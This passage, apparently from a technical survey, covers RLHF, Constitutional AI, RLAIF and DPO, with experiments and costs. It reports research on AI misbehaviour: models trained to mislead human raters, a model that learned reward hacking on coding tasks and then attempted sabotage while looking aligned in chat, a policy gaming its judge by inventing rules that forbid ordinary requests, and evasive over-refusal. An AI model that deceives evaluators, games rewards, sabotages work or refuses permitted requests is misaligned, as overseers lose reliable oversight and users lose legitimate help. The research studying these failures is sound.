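Other researchers have since found serious problems with the reading experiment. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined its code for *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found that it cut the passages to about 480 tokens. In 86–88% of cases, the remaining text did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model was not given the passage at all, so it could not reward the policy for being right. The policy therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and training could improve little besides the plausibility of its arguments.

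Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the general reward model, using a newer Llama model and giving both the policy and the reward model the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the study with human evaluators or rerun the other two experiments. They found that the programming task's code cut off about a third of the prompts and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense programs.

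Another version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They argue that developers with less computing power commonly cut long inputs, and that hiding the passage from the reward model imitates a person too busy to read it. The second point is reasonable, since many raters work in a hurry. But a busy rater would not stop the policy from reading the passage, so the experiment made honest answers harder to learn than they normally are. The experiment still shows that models trained this way can fool people, but it is poor evidence of how often ordinary RLHF produces such models.

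The usual response to this problem is to help the raters. Wen and colleagues list several ways: splitting a task into smaller parts, generating tests, having a model criticize the answer, or having two models debate it. They note that most studies of these methods haven't tested them on subtle, misleading errors. A critic would have to find errors that the policy's training has made hard to notice, which may be harder than finding ordinary mistakes.

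### When specialists disagree

A developer could also hire specialists, who should be harder to fool. But *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) found that mental health specialists disagreed about what a good answer was. Three certified psychiatrists spent 90 minutes discussing the rating scales and practising together. They then scored 360 answers from 1 to 5 on eight qualities. The answers came from four language models responding to invented messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis and addiction.

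The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the answers. By a common convention, values below 0.40 are poor. Agreement on the eight qualities ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raised the range to 0.223–0.556, still below the 0.60 that counts as good. Agreement may be low partly because the answers were similar in quality, which leaves less real variation to detect.

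The psychiatrists agreed least on how clearly an answer stated the limits of what an AI can do, because they had different standards for it. One gave high marks only if the model explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional, and gave 92% of answers a 2. Another was satisfied if the answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Of the 170 answers to which the second psychiatrist gave a 4, the stricter one gave 163 a 2. Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement, was −0.203 for this quality, which means they agreed less than they would have by chance.

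The psychiatrists' ratings of 4 and 2 average to 3, which neither of them believed was right. A reward model trained on such averages would learn compromises like this one. Casper and colleagues classify this problem as a fault of the reward model. Collecting more labels would make the average more precise, but neither psychiatrist would find it more acceptable.

The psychiatrists' scores also varied more on answers about suicidal thoughts and hallucinations, where mistakes are most dangerous, than on answers about attention-deficit disorder. But the study involved only three psychiatrists, and they gave each answer an absolute score, so it doesn't show how much they would have disagreed if they had chosen the better of two answers.

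Jafari and colleagues recommend that developers publish agreement figures, ask experts to state their approach before they start, and keep the experts' judgments separate where they conflict. A developer building a tool for a crisis line could then give more weight to experts whose approach suits it, and wide disagreement could prompt a human review. A written rule would be enough for some disputes. For example, a developer could decide whether the model must say it is an AI, and raters could apply that decision consistently, although this wouldn't establish which psychiatrist was right.

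### Good behaviour that stays in chat

A policy can also fail even when the raters' judgments and the reward model's scores are all correct. Casper and colleagues class this as a fundamental limitation, because correct rewards on the training prompts don't determine what the policy does elsewhere.

Anthropic reported an example in November 2025. One of its models learned to cheat on coding tasks during reinforcement learning and then began to misbehave more widely, including by attempting sabotage. Researchers gave the model RLHF training on ordinary chat prompts. Afterwards it behaved well in tests that resembled chat, but it still misbehaved on agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools to carry out a job. A developer who tested it only in conversation would have thought the training had worked.

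Using a wider variety of prompts in the RLHF training reduced the problem, so this was a limit of chat-only training more than of human feedback in general. But wider training is expensive if people supply the labels, because a rater comparing two attempts at an agentic task may have to follow a long series of commands and file changes and notice the one that shouldn't be there.

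## Constitutional AI and RLAIF: labels from a model instead of people

A developer who can't afford to have people read long records of agentic work can have a model compare the attempts instead, a method called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic introduced this approach in *Constitutional AI* (2022). They used a model's labels to train their assistant to avoid harm, but still used people's labels to train it to be helpful.

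### From written principles to a trained model

The researchers began with models that Anthropic had trained by ordinary RLHF on helpfulness labels alone, the largest with 52 billion parameters. Models trained this way often help with harmful requests. The researchers gave them 182,831 prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. People had written 42,496 of these prompts, and a model had written the rest.

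In response to a request for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, the model recommended an app. The researchers asked it to point out anything harmful, unethical or illegal in its answer, and it wrote that hacking the network would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be against the law. They then told it to rewrite the answer without the harmful content, and it advised against the idea and warned of legal trouble. Each prompt went through four rounds of critique and revision, and each round used one of 16 written principles, picked at random. Such principles make up the "constitution".

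The first revision usually removed most of the harm, and later ones changed less. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revised answers were still better than the originals. With the largest models, asking for a revision without any critique worked almost as well. Bai and colleagues kept the critiques partly because they make the model's reasoning easier to inspect.

The researchers then used supervised learning to fine-tune a pretrained model on the revised answers, mixed with the helpful model's answers to 135,296 ordinary prompts to keep the new model useful. This let reinforcement learning start from a policy that already avoided much of the harm.

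To get harmlessness labels, the researchers had the fine-tuned model write two answers to each harmful prompt. A separate pretrained model, the feedback model, received the conversation, the two answers as options A and B, and one of 16 principles for comparing them. One principle is to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely ...".

The label was the probability that the feedback model gave to each option, and not just its choice. Let $p$ be the probability it gives to answer A, and $\Delta$ the reward model's score for A minus its score for B. Training then minimizes

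$$-\,p\log\sigma(\Delta)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-\Delta),$$

which is lowest when $\sigma(\Delta)=p$. If the feedback model gives A 70%, the reward model learns a score difference of about 0.85, whereas a plain label of "A is better" would keep pushing the difference up. The probabilities worked much better than plain labels. But when the feedback model wrote out its reasoning first, it usually committed itself to one answer, with a probability close to 0 or 1. The researchers moved these extreme values to 40% or 60%, which limits the target difference to about 0.41. Without this limit, the trained assistant gave more extreme responses.

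The last stage was ordinary RLHF. The researchers trained a reward model on the 182,831 harmlessness comparisons from the feedback model and 135,296 helpfulness comparisons from people, then used it to train the policy.

People therefore still supplied 43% of the comparisons. They also wrote the principles, the helpfulness prompts and some of the harmful prompts. The model that produced the critiques had learned from human helpfulness labels. At $0.67 each, the low price in the Llama 2 estimate, harmlessness labels from people would have cost about $122,000.

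Crowdworkers found the new assistant less harmful than one that Anthropic had trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. It was also almost never evasive, while the older assistant often replied that it couldn't answer. However, Anthropic had changed its instructions to workers between the two rounds of labeling. Those who labeled the older training data chose the less harmful answer, which often rewarded evasion, while those who judged the finished assistants were told to prefer an answer that explained its objections. Because the older labels reflected a goal that Anthropic had since revised, the comparison is a poor test of human labels in general. It does illustrate one advantage of written principles, which is that a developer can change a sentence and have a model relabel everything instead of buying new human labels.

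Overoptimization occurred here too. With too much training, the assistant became harsh towards people who asked harmful questions, or added stock reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage accusatory answers, and thought the behaviour improved.

### The same comparisons with two sets of labels

A fairer test uses human and model labels on the same pairs. Google's researchers did this in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* for three tasks: summarizing Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. They took existing human comparisons from OpenAI and Anthropic and had Google's PaLM 2 Large label the same pairs. They trained one reward model on the human labels and another on PaLM 2 Large's labels, and trained a policy against each. All the reward models and policies were versions of the much smaller PaLM 2 Extra-Small.

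People judged the results. The table gives the share of comparisons that the first policy won and, in brackets, an estimate of that share for answers of equal length.

| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| AI labels against SFT | 71% (59%) | 63% (61%) |
| Human labels against SFT | 73% (61%) | 64% (61%) |
| AI labels against human labels | 50% (47%) | 52% (50%) |

Neither kind of label had a statistically significant advantage on these two tasks. For harmless dialogue, people rated each answer separately. They rated 88% of answers from the policy trained on AI labels as harmless, compared with 76% from the policy trained on human labels and 64% from the SFT model.

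PaLM 2 Large chose the same summary as the human labeler 78% of the time, while people in OpenAI's project had agreed with one another 73–77% of the time. This comparison favors the model because the researchers tested it only on pairs where the human labeler had been confident. On the dialogue tasks, the model agreed with people on about 70% of pairs. The experiment shows that AI labels can replace the labels in these public datasets, which came mostly from crowdworkers, but not that they can replace more careful human work.

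The researchers also tried leaving out the reward model. In this version, PaLM 2 Extra-Small rated each answer from 1 to 10 during the reinforcement learning, and the reward was its average rating weighted by probability,

$$s(y\mid x)=\sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i\mid y,x),$$

rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. People preferred the resulting summaries to those of the SFT model 74% of the time. They also preferred them 60% of the time to summaries from a policy whose reward model had learned from the same small judge's labels. A reward model trained once goes out of date as the policy changes, and direct scoring avoids this.

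Direct scoring removes the human labels and the learned reward model, but the judge has to process every answer the policy writes. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* that strong judges handle unfamiliar answers better than reward models but cost far more to run. They therefore use the reward model by default and call the judge only when the reward model is uncertain.

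### What the price per label leaves out

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* puts the price of an AI label at $0.06. The calculation uses the 2023 list price of OpenAI's GPT-4, although PaLM 2 supplied the labels in the experiment. GPT-4 cost $0.03 per 1,000 tokens read and $0.06 per 1,000 written. Each comparison required reading 830 tokens and writing 61 tokens of reasoning, and the judge made it twice, with the answers in both orders. In dollars, that comes to

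$$2\left(830\times\frac{0.03}{1000}+61\times\frac{0.06}{1000}\right)\approx 0.057.$$

A human label for the same task costs $0.67 at the low price in the Llama 2 estimate, nearly 12 times as much as a model's label. Labeling the roughly 92,000 comparisons in OpenAI's summarization data would cost about $5,300 with a model and $62,000 with people.

The price of an AI label doesn't include the considerable work of setting up the labeling. The researchers tried 11 versions of the instructions for summaries alone, and compared them by checking the AI judge against 3,000 to 4,000 human-labeled pairs per task. They already had those pairs, but a developer with a new task would have to buy them, at $2,000 to $2,700 per task. At Lambert's 2026 price of less than a cent per AI label, labeling all 92,000 pairs would cost under $920, so checking the judge could cost more than all of its labels.

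Skipping the check would be risky, because small differences between judges can matter. Better instructions raised the judge's agreement with people on summaries from 76.1% to 78.0%, and people preferred the resulting policy's summaries 59% of the time. This was a single comparison between two policies, and adjusting for length reduced the figure to 55%. The worse policy's reward model agreed with people more often, so choosing by reward model accuracy would have selected the worse policy. A developer therefore also needs people to judge the final policy.

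### Sending the hard comparisons to people

AI labels are cheap and human labels are sometimes better, so a developer might want to use both. Pooling them didn't help in Google's experiment. A reward model trained on both sets of summary labels produced a policy that beat the SFT model 71% of the time, compared with 74% for human labels alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Later methods try to send each comparison to whichever kind of labeler will judge it better.

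*RLTHF*, from Microsoft, uses a reward model to find the AI labels most likely to be wrong. GPT-4o first labels every pair of answers, and the reward model is trained on those labels. It then scores both answers in each pair. A much higher score for the answer GPT-4o chose suggests that the label is right, while a much lower one suggests that it is wrong, and the software reverses it without asking anyone. People label some of the pairs in between. The next reward model is trained on these human labels, each repeated several times to give it more weight, and on the AI labels that look most reliable. The cycle then repeats.

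On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, GPT-4o's labels were 74.7% accurate. With human labels for 6% of the pairs, the method produced a reward model that was 89.6% accurate. On OpenAI's summaries, human labels for 7% of the pairs raised accuracy from 78.8% to 88.0%. The researchers then trained policies on the labels and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare the policies' outputs with those of an SFT model.

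| Source of the labels | Win rate, Anthropic dialogue | Win rate, Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels for randomly chosen pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| *RLTHF* | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human labels only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Choosing the right pairs therefore mattered more than simply adding human labels. Anthropic's dataset has 161,000 training pairs, so 6% is about 9,700 labels. At $0.67 each, they would cost $6,500, compared with $108,000 for the whole set. The saving would probably be smaller in practice, because people take longer over difficult pairs.

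The "human" labels in this experiment also came partly from a model. The researchers trained a reward model on the original human labels, reversed every label it disagreed with (25% of them for the dialogue data and 20% for the summaries), and treated the result as correct. The reversals probably removed more mistakes than they introduced, since a policy trained on the altered dialogue labels did better than one trained on the originals. But labels corrected by one reward model are likely to be easier for another to learn than the judgments of real people, so the 6% figure is probably optimistic.

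Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI looked for a good mixture of human and GPT-4 labels for the whole dataset instead of looking for individual errors. *Hybrid preferences* (Miranda, 2024) describes how they collected both kinds of label for more than 10,000 pairs, a dataset they call MultiPref. They trained reward models on different mixtures and scored each one on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. They then fit a regression to predict the score from the kinds of pairs that people had labeled, such as those with long prompts or very similar answers. This let them compare many mixtures without training a reward model on each, and pick the one with the highest predicted score.

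The best mixture for MultiPref used human labels for about 37% of the pairs and scored higher than human labels alone. Three other datasets showed similar patterns. Human labels helped most when a prompt raised moderate safety concerns or had moderately complex requirements. Miranda suggests that simple cases may not need a person, while the most complex may be as hard for people as for models. Building the predictor required human and model labels for every pair in MultiPref, so the saving comes only when a developer applies it to new data.

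### Twenty-six million pairs

Human labels also made a large difference in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a much bigger project that collected 40 million public preference pairs and used 26 million of them to train reward models. At $0.67 each, human labels for those 26 million pairs would cost $17.4 million.

Researchers at Skywork AI concentrated human work on fewer than a million pairs. Over eight rounds, they trained a reward model, found the human-checked pairs it got wrong and looked for similar unchecked pairs. Several language models labeled those, with up to eight human-checked examples in the prompt. For the remaining tens of millions of pairs, the software kept labels that the reward models agreed with and sent many of the doubtful ones back to the language models. The best model from the main release, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 85.8 on seven tests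 of reward models, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

To see which labels mattered, the researchers repeated the first round with different kinds of checking. The reward model's average score rose by 0.1 points when language models checked the pairs without human examples, and by 2.3 when people checked them. Language models given similar human-checked examples raised the score by 0.9 points more than they did without them. Even 12 million unchecked pairs failed to improve on the initial reward model.

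However, the human checkers had a lot of help from AI. In a separate test, people who saw only the conversation and two answers improved the score by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when they also had a language model's notes on what a good answer should contain, and 3.2 points when they had search engines and AI assistants as well. Those who used a chatbot were still responsible for the final judgment, unlike the OpenAI contractors who secretly let one do their work.

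Liu, Zeng and colleagues conclude that fully automatic checking was not good enough, but they couldn't afford to run the strongest reasoning models of the time at that scale. Models have improved a lot since, so the 0.1-point result may no longer hold. They also found that raising a RewardBench score from about 80 to over 90 often brought no improvement on other tests, which casts some doubt on the Allen Institute's result.

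### Inherited bias and borrowed human judgment

One objection to AI feedback is that the judge passes its own biases on to the policy. Some of these, such as position bias, are easy to measure. When Google's researchers swapped the order of two summaries, PaLM 2 Large chose the same position both times in 18% of cases, usually the first. PaLM 2 Extra-Small did so in 56% of cases, almost always choosing the second. Averaging the judgments from both orders cancels much of this bias but requires two judgments per pair instead of one.

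Asking the same judge many times doesn't fix its other faults. When the researchers averaged 16 judgments, each with freshly sampled reasoning, agreement with people fell from 78.0% to between 72.8% and 76.2%. The Skywork team found strong biases that differed between language models, so it combined several. Some biases may be shared by all the judges, and the model being trained can learn to exploit them, as the Llama model did when it earned high scores by inventing a policy that forbade ordinary requests.

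There is less evidence that such biases make AI labels worse than human ones overall. In Google's experiment, policies trained on AI labels sometimes wrote less fluent summaries, while those trained on human labels sometimes made up details. When people rated 70 examples without knowing which policy wrote which summary, the difference wasn't statistically significant. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* nonetheless recommends trained human experts as the standard for medicine, law and employment, where an amplified bias could do serious harm.

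Another objection, that AI feedback only recycles the human writing and ratings that shaped the judge, is partly true. Anthropic's critiques came from a model trained with RLHF, and a judge always depends on a great deal of human text. But it doesn't need RLHF of its own to give useful labels. Anthropic's feedback model was only pretrained in the basic version, and PaLM 2 had learned to follow instructions without any reinforcement learning.

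The judge also doesn't have to be better than the policy. In one of Google's tests on helpful dialogue, the judge and the starting policy were the same model, and people preferred the trained policy to the original 66% of the time. This suggests that the model could recognize better answers than it usually wrote.

But a model can't supply preferences it has never learned. When Microsoft's researchers ran their method with no human labels, accuracy on the dialogue data rose only from 75.0% to 75.7% after five rounds. With human labels, it reached 87.7%. A developer can very cheaply get labels from a model that reflect a general standard of a good answer, but may still have to pay people to find out what a particular group of users wants.

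### Written rules in later training

AI feedback now has uses well beyond preference labels. Lambert describes developers using the same kind of AI judge to evaluate models and score answers against rubrics. Anthropic and OpenAI have also given written rules a larger role in training.

In January 2026 Anthropic published a much longer constitution for its Claude models, which mostly explains why Anthropic wants the behaviour it describes. According to the announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, Claude uses the document to create several kinds of training data, including conversations where the constitution is relevant, answers that fit its values, and rankings of possible answers. The answers and rankings play much the same roles as the revisions and harmlessness labels did in 2022.

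OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company trained its o-series reasoning models on safety rules. A model trained only to be helpful receives a prompt along with the relevant rules, and writes out its reasoning about them before answering. A judge model that also has the rules selects the best examples. OpenAI then removes the rules from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the reasoning and answers, so that it learns to recall the rules by itself. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the judge scores new answers against the rules. People write the rules but don't have to write or label any answers.

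In the 2022 version of Constitutional AI, the principles affected the assistant only through the revisions and labels. OpenAI's method also teaches the model the rules themselves, so it can reason about them when answering a user. During reinforcement learning, the judge receives only the answer, not the reasoning, because rewarding the reasoning directly could teach the model to write reasoning that merely looks good.

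## Direct preference optimization: training without a reward model

AI labels make preference pairs cheaper, but developers who use them usually still train a reward model and run reinforcement learning against it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) removes both steps. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* that a policy can learn directly from preference pairs, with nearly the same loss that trains a reward model.

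### From the objective to the loss

The derivation starts from InstructGPT's objective without the pretraining term. Let $h_\pi(y)=\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ be the log ratio in its KL penalty. For a prompt $x$, the policy $\pi$ should maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)-\beta\,h_\pi(y)\big].$$

The first step is to find the best policy. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the problem into minimizing the average of $h_\pi(y)-r(x,y)/\beta$. Now define

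$$Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad \pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities in $\pi^*$ add up to 1. The quantity to minimize is then $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)-\log Z(x)$. The policy doesn't affect $Z(x)$, and a KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is $\pi^*$, the one used earlier to show how training amplifies sycophancy.

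This formula can't be used directly for training, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{50}$ answers that are just ten tokens long.

The second step is to solve the formula for the reward. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\,h_{\pi^*}(y)+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The third step is to substitute this reward into the Bradley-Terry loss, which depends only on the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. Both rewards contain the same $\beta\log Z(x)$, so it cancels. Putting the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi^*$ gives the DPO loss:

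$$L_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,h_{\pi_\theta}(y_w)-\beta\,h_{\pi_\theta}(y_l)\big)\Big].$$

Suppose that $\beta=0.1$ and that the reference model gives the preferred answer a probability of 0.02 and the rejected one 0.04. The policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so both log ratios are 0 and the loss is $-\log\sigma(0)$, or 0.693. Later in training the policy gives the preferred answer 0.04 and the rejected one 0.02. The loss is now

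$$-\log\sigma(0.1\log 2-0.1\log 0.5)=-\log\sigma(0.139)\approx 0.626.$$

The loss has barely moved because, when $\beta$ is small, the probabilities have to change a lot to express a clear preference. Such changes are easy in long answers. If the policy makes each of 100 tokens 5% more probable, the whole answer becomes about 130 times as probable.

Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and the update is larger for pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

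### What DPO saves

DPO doesn't require training a reward model or PPO's critic, and the policy doesn't write answers during training. DPO still uses a reference model, but because the pairs are fixed, the developer can compute its probabilities once and then unload it. With 7-billion-parameter networks, the same calculation that gave 280 gigabytes for PPO gives 140 for DPO with the reference model loaded. Without it, DPO needs 126 gigabytes, the same as SFT. Lambert puts the saving from unloading the reference model much higher, at half of peak memory, so the saving probably depends on the training software.

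The saving in time is larger. *Tulu 3* (2024), from the Allen Institute, reports that PPO took about 28 hours on two nodes (groups of GPUs) and DPO about 4 hours on one, so PPO used about 14 times as much computing. Most of PPO's time goes on writing answers, which took more than 95% of the training time in the experiments in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024).

DPO takes about as much computing as SFT. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) gives 52 GPU-hours for SFT and 48 for DPO on a model with 2.8 billion parameters, and 30 and 49 on one with 7 billion.

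DPO needs as many labels as a reward model does. In *GAW-PO* (2026), one training run on about 209,000 pairs took roughly 40 GPU-hours for a 7-billion-parameter model, or about $100 at $2.50 per GPU-hour. Human labels for the same pairs would cost about $140,000 at $0.67 each, and AI labels under $2,100 at less than a cent each. A developer who buys human labels therefore saves only a small part of the total cost by switching to DPO. The switch matters more to developers who use AI labels or public data, or who lack the engineers to keep PPO running.

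### Results against PPO

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models with up to 6 billion parameters. On summaries of Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge, DPO beat human-written summaries 61% of the time and PPO beat them 57% of the time. When people compared the two methods' summaries, they chose DPO's 58% of the time. On news articles, which neither policy had trained on, DPO won 36% of comparisons with human-written summaries and PPO won 26%.

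The dialogue test provided weaker evidence because the only available PPO model, a public one, did no better than the base model. The researchers instead used the best of 128 sampled answers as a rough substitute for PPO, and DPO did about as well as that substitute or better.

Later comparisons that took more care over PPO mostly favoured it. Ivison and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model, Tülu 2, with both DPO and PPO on the same preference pairs from five datasets. PPO scored 0.7 points higher than DPO on average across 11 benchmarks. It scored 2.9 points higher in coding and 2.3 higher in safety, but 2.5 lower in truthfulness. The table shows results for the best dataset, UltraFeedback, which contains about 61,000 pairs judged by GPT-4.

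| Training | Coding | Truthfulness | Following instructions | Average of all categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 45.1 | 56.6 | 44.2 | 56.8 |
| DPO | 45.9 | 69.3 | 52.8 | 61.0 |
| PPO, 13-billion reward model | 47.7 | 71.5 | 54.4 | 62.2 |
| PPO, 70-billion reward model | 47.3 | 72.3 | 55.8 | 62.8 |

DPO raised the average score by 4.2 points over SFT, and PPO with a reward model of the same size added another 1.2. Some of PPO's gain may be noise, since it scored 61.7 with the same settings in another of the paper's experiments. When the researchers made PPO five times faster by generating answers in larger batches, its score fell to 61.1, about the same as DPO's. The choice of data mattered more than the algorithm. Across 14 datasets, DPO's average ranged from 51.5 to 61.0, and the lowest scores, from Chatbot Arena votes, were well below SFT's.

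Settings can also matter more than the algorithm. In one set of trials for Tülu 3, the SFT model averaged 55.7, the best PPO run 55.5 and ordinary DPO 55.2. A version of DPO that divides each log ratio by the answer's length, to counter the preference for long answers, scored from 46.8 to 57.3 depending on its settings. Developers can try more settings when each run takes less compute.

PPO is at least as sensitive as DPO to how it is implemented. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, found that a basic version of PPO cut a 34-billion-parameter model's success on introductory programming problems from 38.6% to 18.0%. With larger batches, normalized advantages and a slowly updated reference model, PPO instead raised it to 44.4%. Earlier comparisons may have favoured DPO partly because their PPO was poorly tuned.

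GPT-4 preferred this tuned PPO's answers in 42% of dialogue comparisons and DPO's in 30%, and the rest were ties. The gap was much wider on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems. The SFT model solved 15.2% of them, PPO raised this to 22.4%, and DPO lowered it to zero, with many of its outputs being meaningless snippets of code. PPO received its reward from running tests on its own programs, while DPO trained on a fixed set of correct and incorrect programs, so this result doesn't compare two ways of using the same preferences.

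### Fixed pairs and fresh answers

In PPO, the reward model scores the policy's current answers. DPO trains on pairs of answers that often come from other models, and even if the policy generated them, its answers soon change during training. If the policy starts producing a new kind of bad answer, no pair in the dataset discourages it.

Xu, Fu and colleagues measured the effect on a dataset of safety comparisons. They began with a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on unrelated instructions.

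| Training | Safe answers |
|---|---|
| SFT on unrelated instructions | 41.6% |
| The same, then DPO | 55.4% |
| The same, then SFT on the dataset's safe answers, then DPO | 71.8% |
| DPO on the policy's own answers, one round | 86.7% |
| DPO on the policy's own answers, four rounds | 99.9% |
| PPO | 99.5% |

The extra SFT helped because it made the policy's answers more like those in the pairs. Fresh answers helped more, but the researchers labeled them with a learned reward model, so this version of DPO loses much of the simplicity that makes the method attractive. Its answers were also less helpful than PPO's.

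Running DPO on newly sampled answers doesn't always close the gap. On CodeContests, a model trained with repeated rounds of DPO on its own programs, labeled by tests, solved only 3.2% of the problems, far fewer than a model trained with SFT alone.

### When the preferred answer becomes less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two log ratios, so training can lower it by making both answers less likely, as long as the rejected one falls further. In the earlier example, the policy raised the preferred answer from 0.02 to 0.04 and lowered the rejected one from 0.04 to 0.02. Lowering them to 0.01 and 0.005 instead would give the same loss, 0.626, but leave the preferred answer half as likely as before training. The probability that both answers lose would go to answers that nobody has compared.

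Xu, Fu and colleagues give an extreme case with three possible answers. The reference model gives each of the first two 50% of the time and never gives the third, and the only label marks the first as better than the second. A policy that gives the first answer 10% of the time, the second never and the third 90% of the time minimizes the DPO loss. The objective that PPO optimizes rules out this policy, because the KL penalty for an answer that the reference model never gives is infinite. A real language model gives every answer some probability, so the penalty would be large but finite.

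Any policy that PPO could reach by exploiting a reward model trained on the same preference pairs provably minimizes the DPO loss too. Leaving out the reward model therefore doesn't prevent overoptimization.

Lambert writes that the preferred answer's probability falls in practice, but the exact effect on the finished model is not well known. This fall may be one reason DPO tends to do slightly worse than methods that use newly generated answers. Variants such as Cal-DPO and AlphaPO change the loss to limit the fall. Developers can monitor it without extra computation, since the training code already calculates these probabilities.

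### Fine-tuning on examples alone

The cheapest option is to stop after SFT and use no preference pairs. The best-known case for this is *LIMA* (2023), in which Zhou, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,000 carefully chosen examples. People judged its answers as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons, and as good as or better than those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, in 65%. The researchers concluded that models learn almost all their knowledge in pretraining and need little data to learn how to present it. But the models compared were built on different pretrained models, so the results don't show how much preference training would have improved LIMA.

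Tests that start from a single model suggest that DPO often improves it considerably. After Tülu 2 had been through SFT, DPO raised its truthfulness score by 12.7 points and its instruction-following score by 8.6. Its factual knowledge score hardly changed, which fits LIMA's claim that models learn almost all their knowledge in pretraining.

More SFT doesn't necessarily give the same benefit as DPO. When Rafailov and colleagues fine-tuned their summarization model on only the preferred answers, it barely improved. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports a similar result for the Allen Institute's OLMo 3, a family of models released with its training data and recipe. Further SFT on answers from Qwen3 32B, a strong Alibaba model, made the reasoning model worse, but pairing those same answers with much poorer ones and training with DPO made it better. At that stage, the model could still learn from the contrast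 between good and bad answers, even though imitating the good ones didn't help.

Further training after SFT does not always help. On introductory programming problems, Xu, Fu and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model solved 30.0% after SFT and 29.4% after PPO. For a narrow task, a developer might reasonably try SFT first and add preference training only if the results fall short. But modern SFT datasets can be much larger than LIMA's 1,000 examples. The reasoning version of OLMo 3 used about 2.3 million, most of them with reasoning written by other models.

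### Where Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 get their pairs

Both families go through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with mostly verifiable rewards. Neither recipe paid people to label the preference pairs.

For most of Tülu 3's pairs, four models drawn at random from a pool answered each prompt. GPT-4o rated every answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The answer with the highest average became the preferred one, and a randomly chosen answer with a lower average became the rejected one. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on 271,409 pairs and the 70-billion-parameter model on 334,302. Including some answers from the Tülu 3 SFT model itself improved the results, as expected from the problem with fixed pairs.

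The choice of judge made little difference. Models trained on labels from five different judges averaged between 56.6 and 57.3, and labels from Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights are public, gave an average within 0.1 points of that from GPT-4o's labels. Adding new prompts helped more than adding pairs for the same prompts. Making 383,000 pairs from 64,000 prompts gave about the same average score as using one pair per prompt.

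The Tülu 3 researchers built some preference pairs without a judge. To teach the model to follow precise instructions, they had GPT-4o relax one requirement in a prompt, such as a word limit, so that an answer to the new prompt would break the original requirement. They used that answer as the rejected response.

OLMo 3's reasoning model relies on this idea throughout. For each of 200,000 prompts, the preferred answer came from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from Qwen3 0.6B, which is about one-fiftieth the size. Nobody compared the answers, because the researchers assumed that the larger model's would usually be better. They wanted to improve the model's abilities more than to match human preferences, which was the original aim of RLHF. This training uses no human labels or reward model, but its loss is still derived from RLHF. The table shows the scores of the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3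 model after each stage.

| Test | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat, judged by a model) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 |

DPO produced most of the improvement in programming and mathematics. It made the model worse at following precise instructions, but reinforcement learning then raised that ability above its level before DPO. Reinforcement learning also helped more after DPO than directly after SFT.

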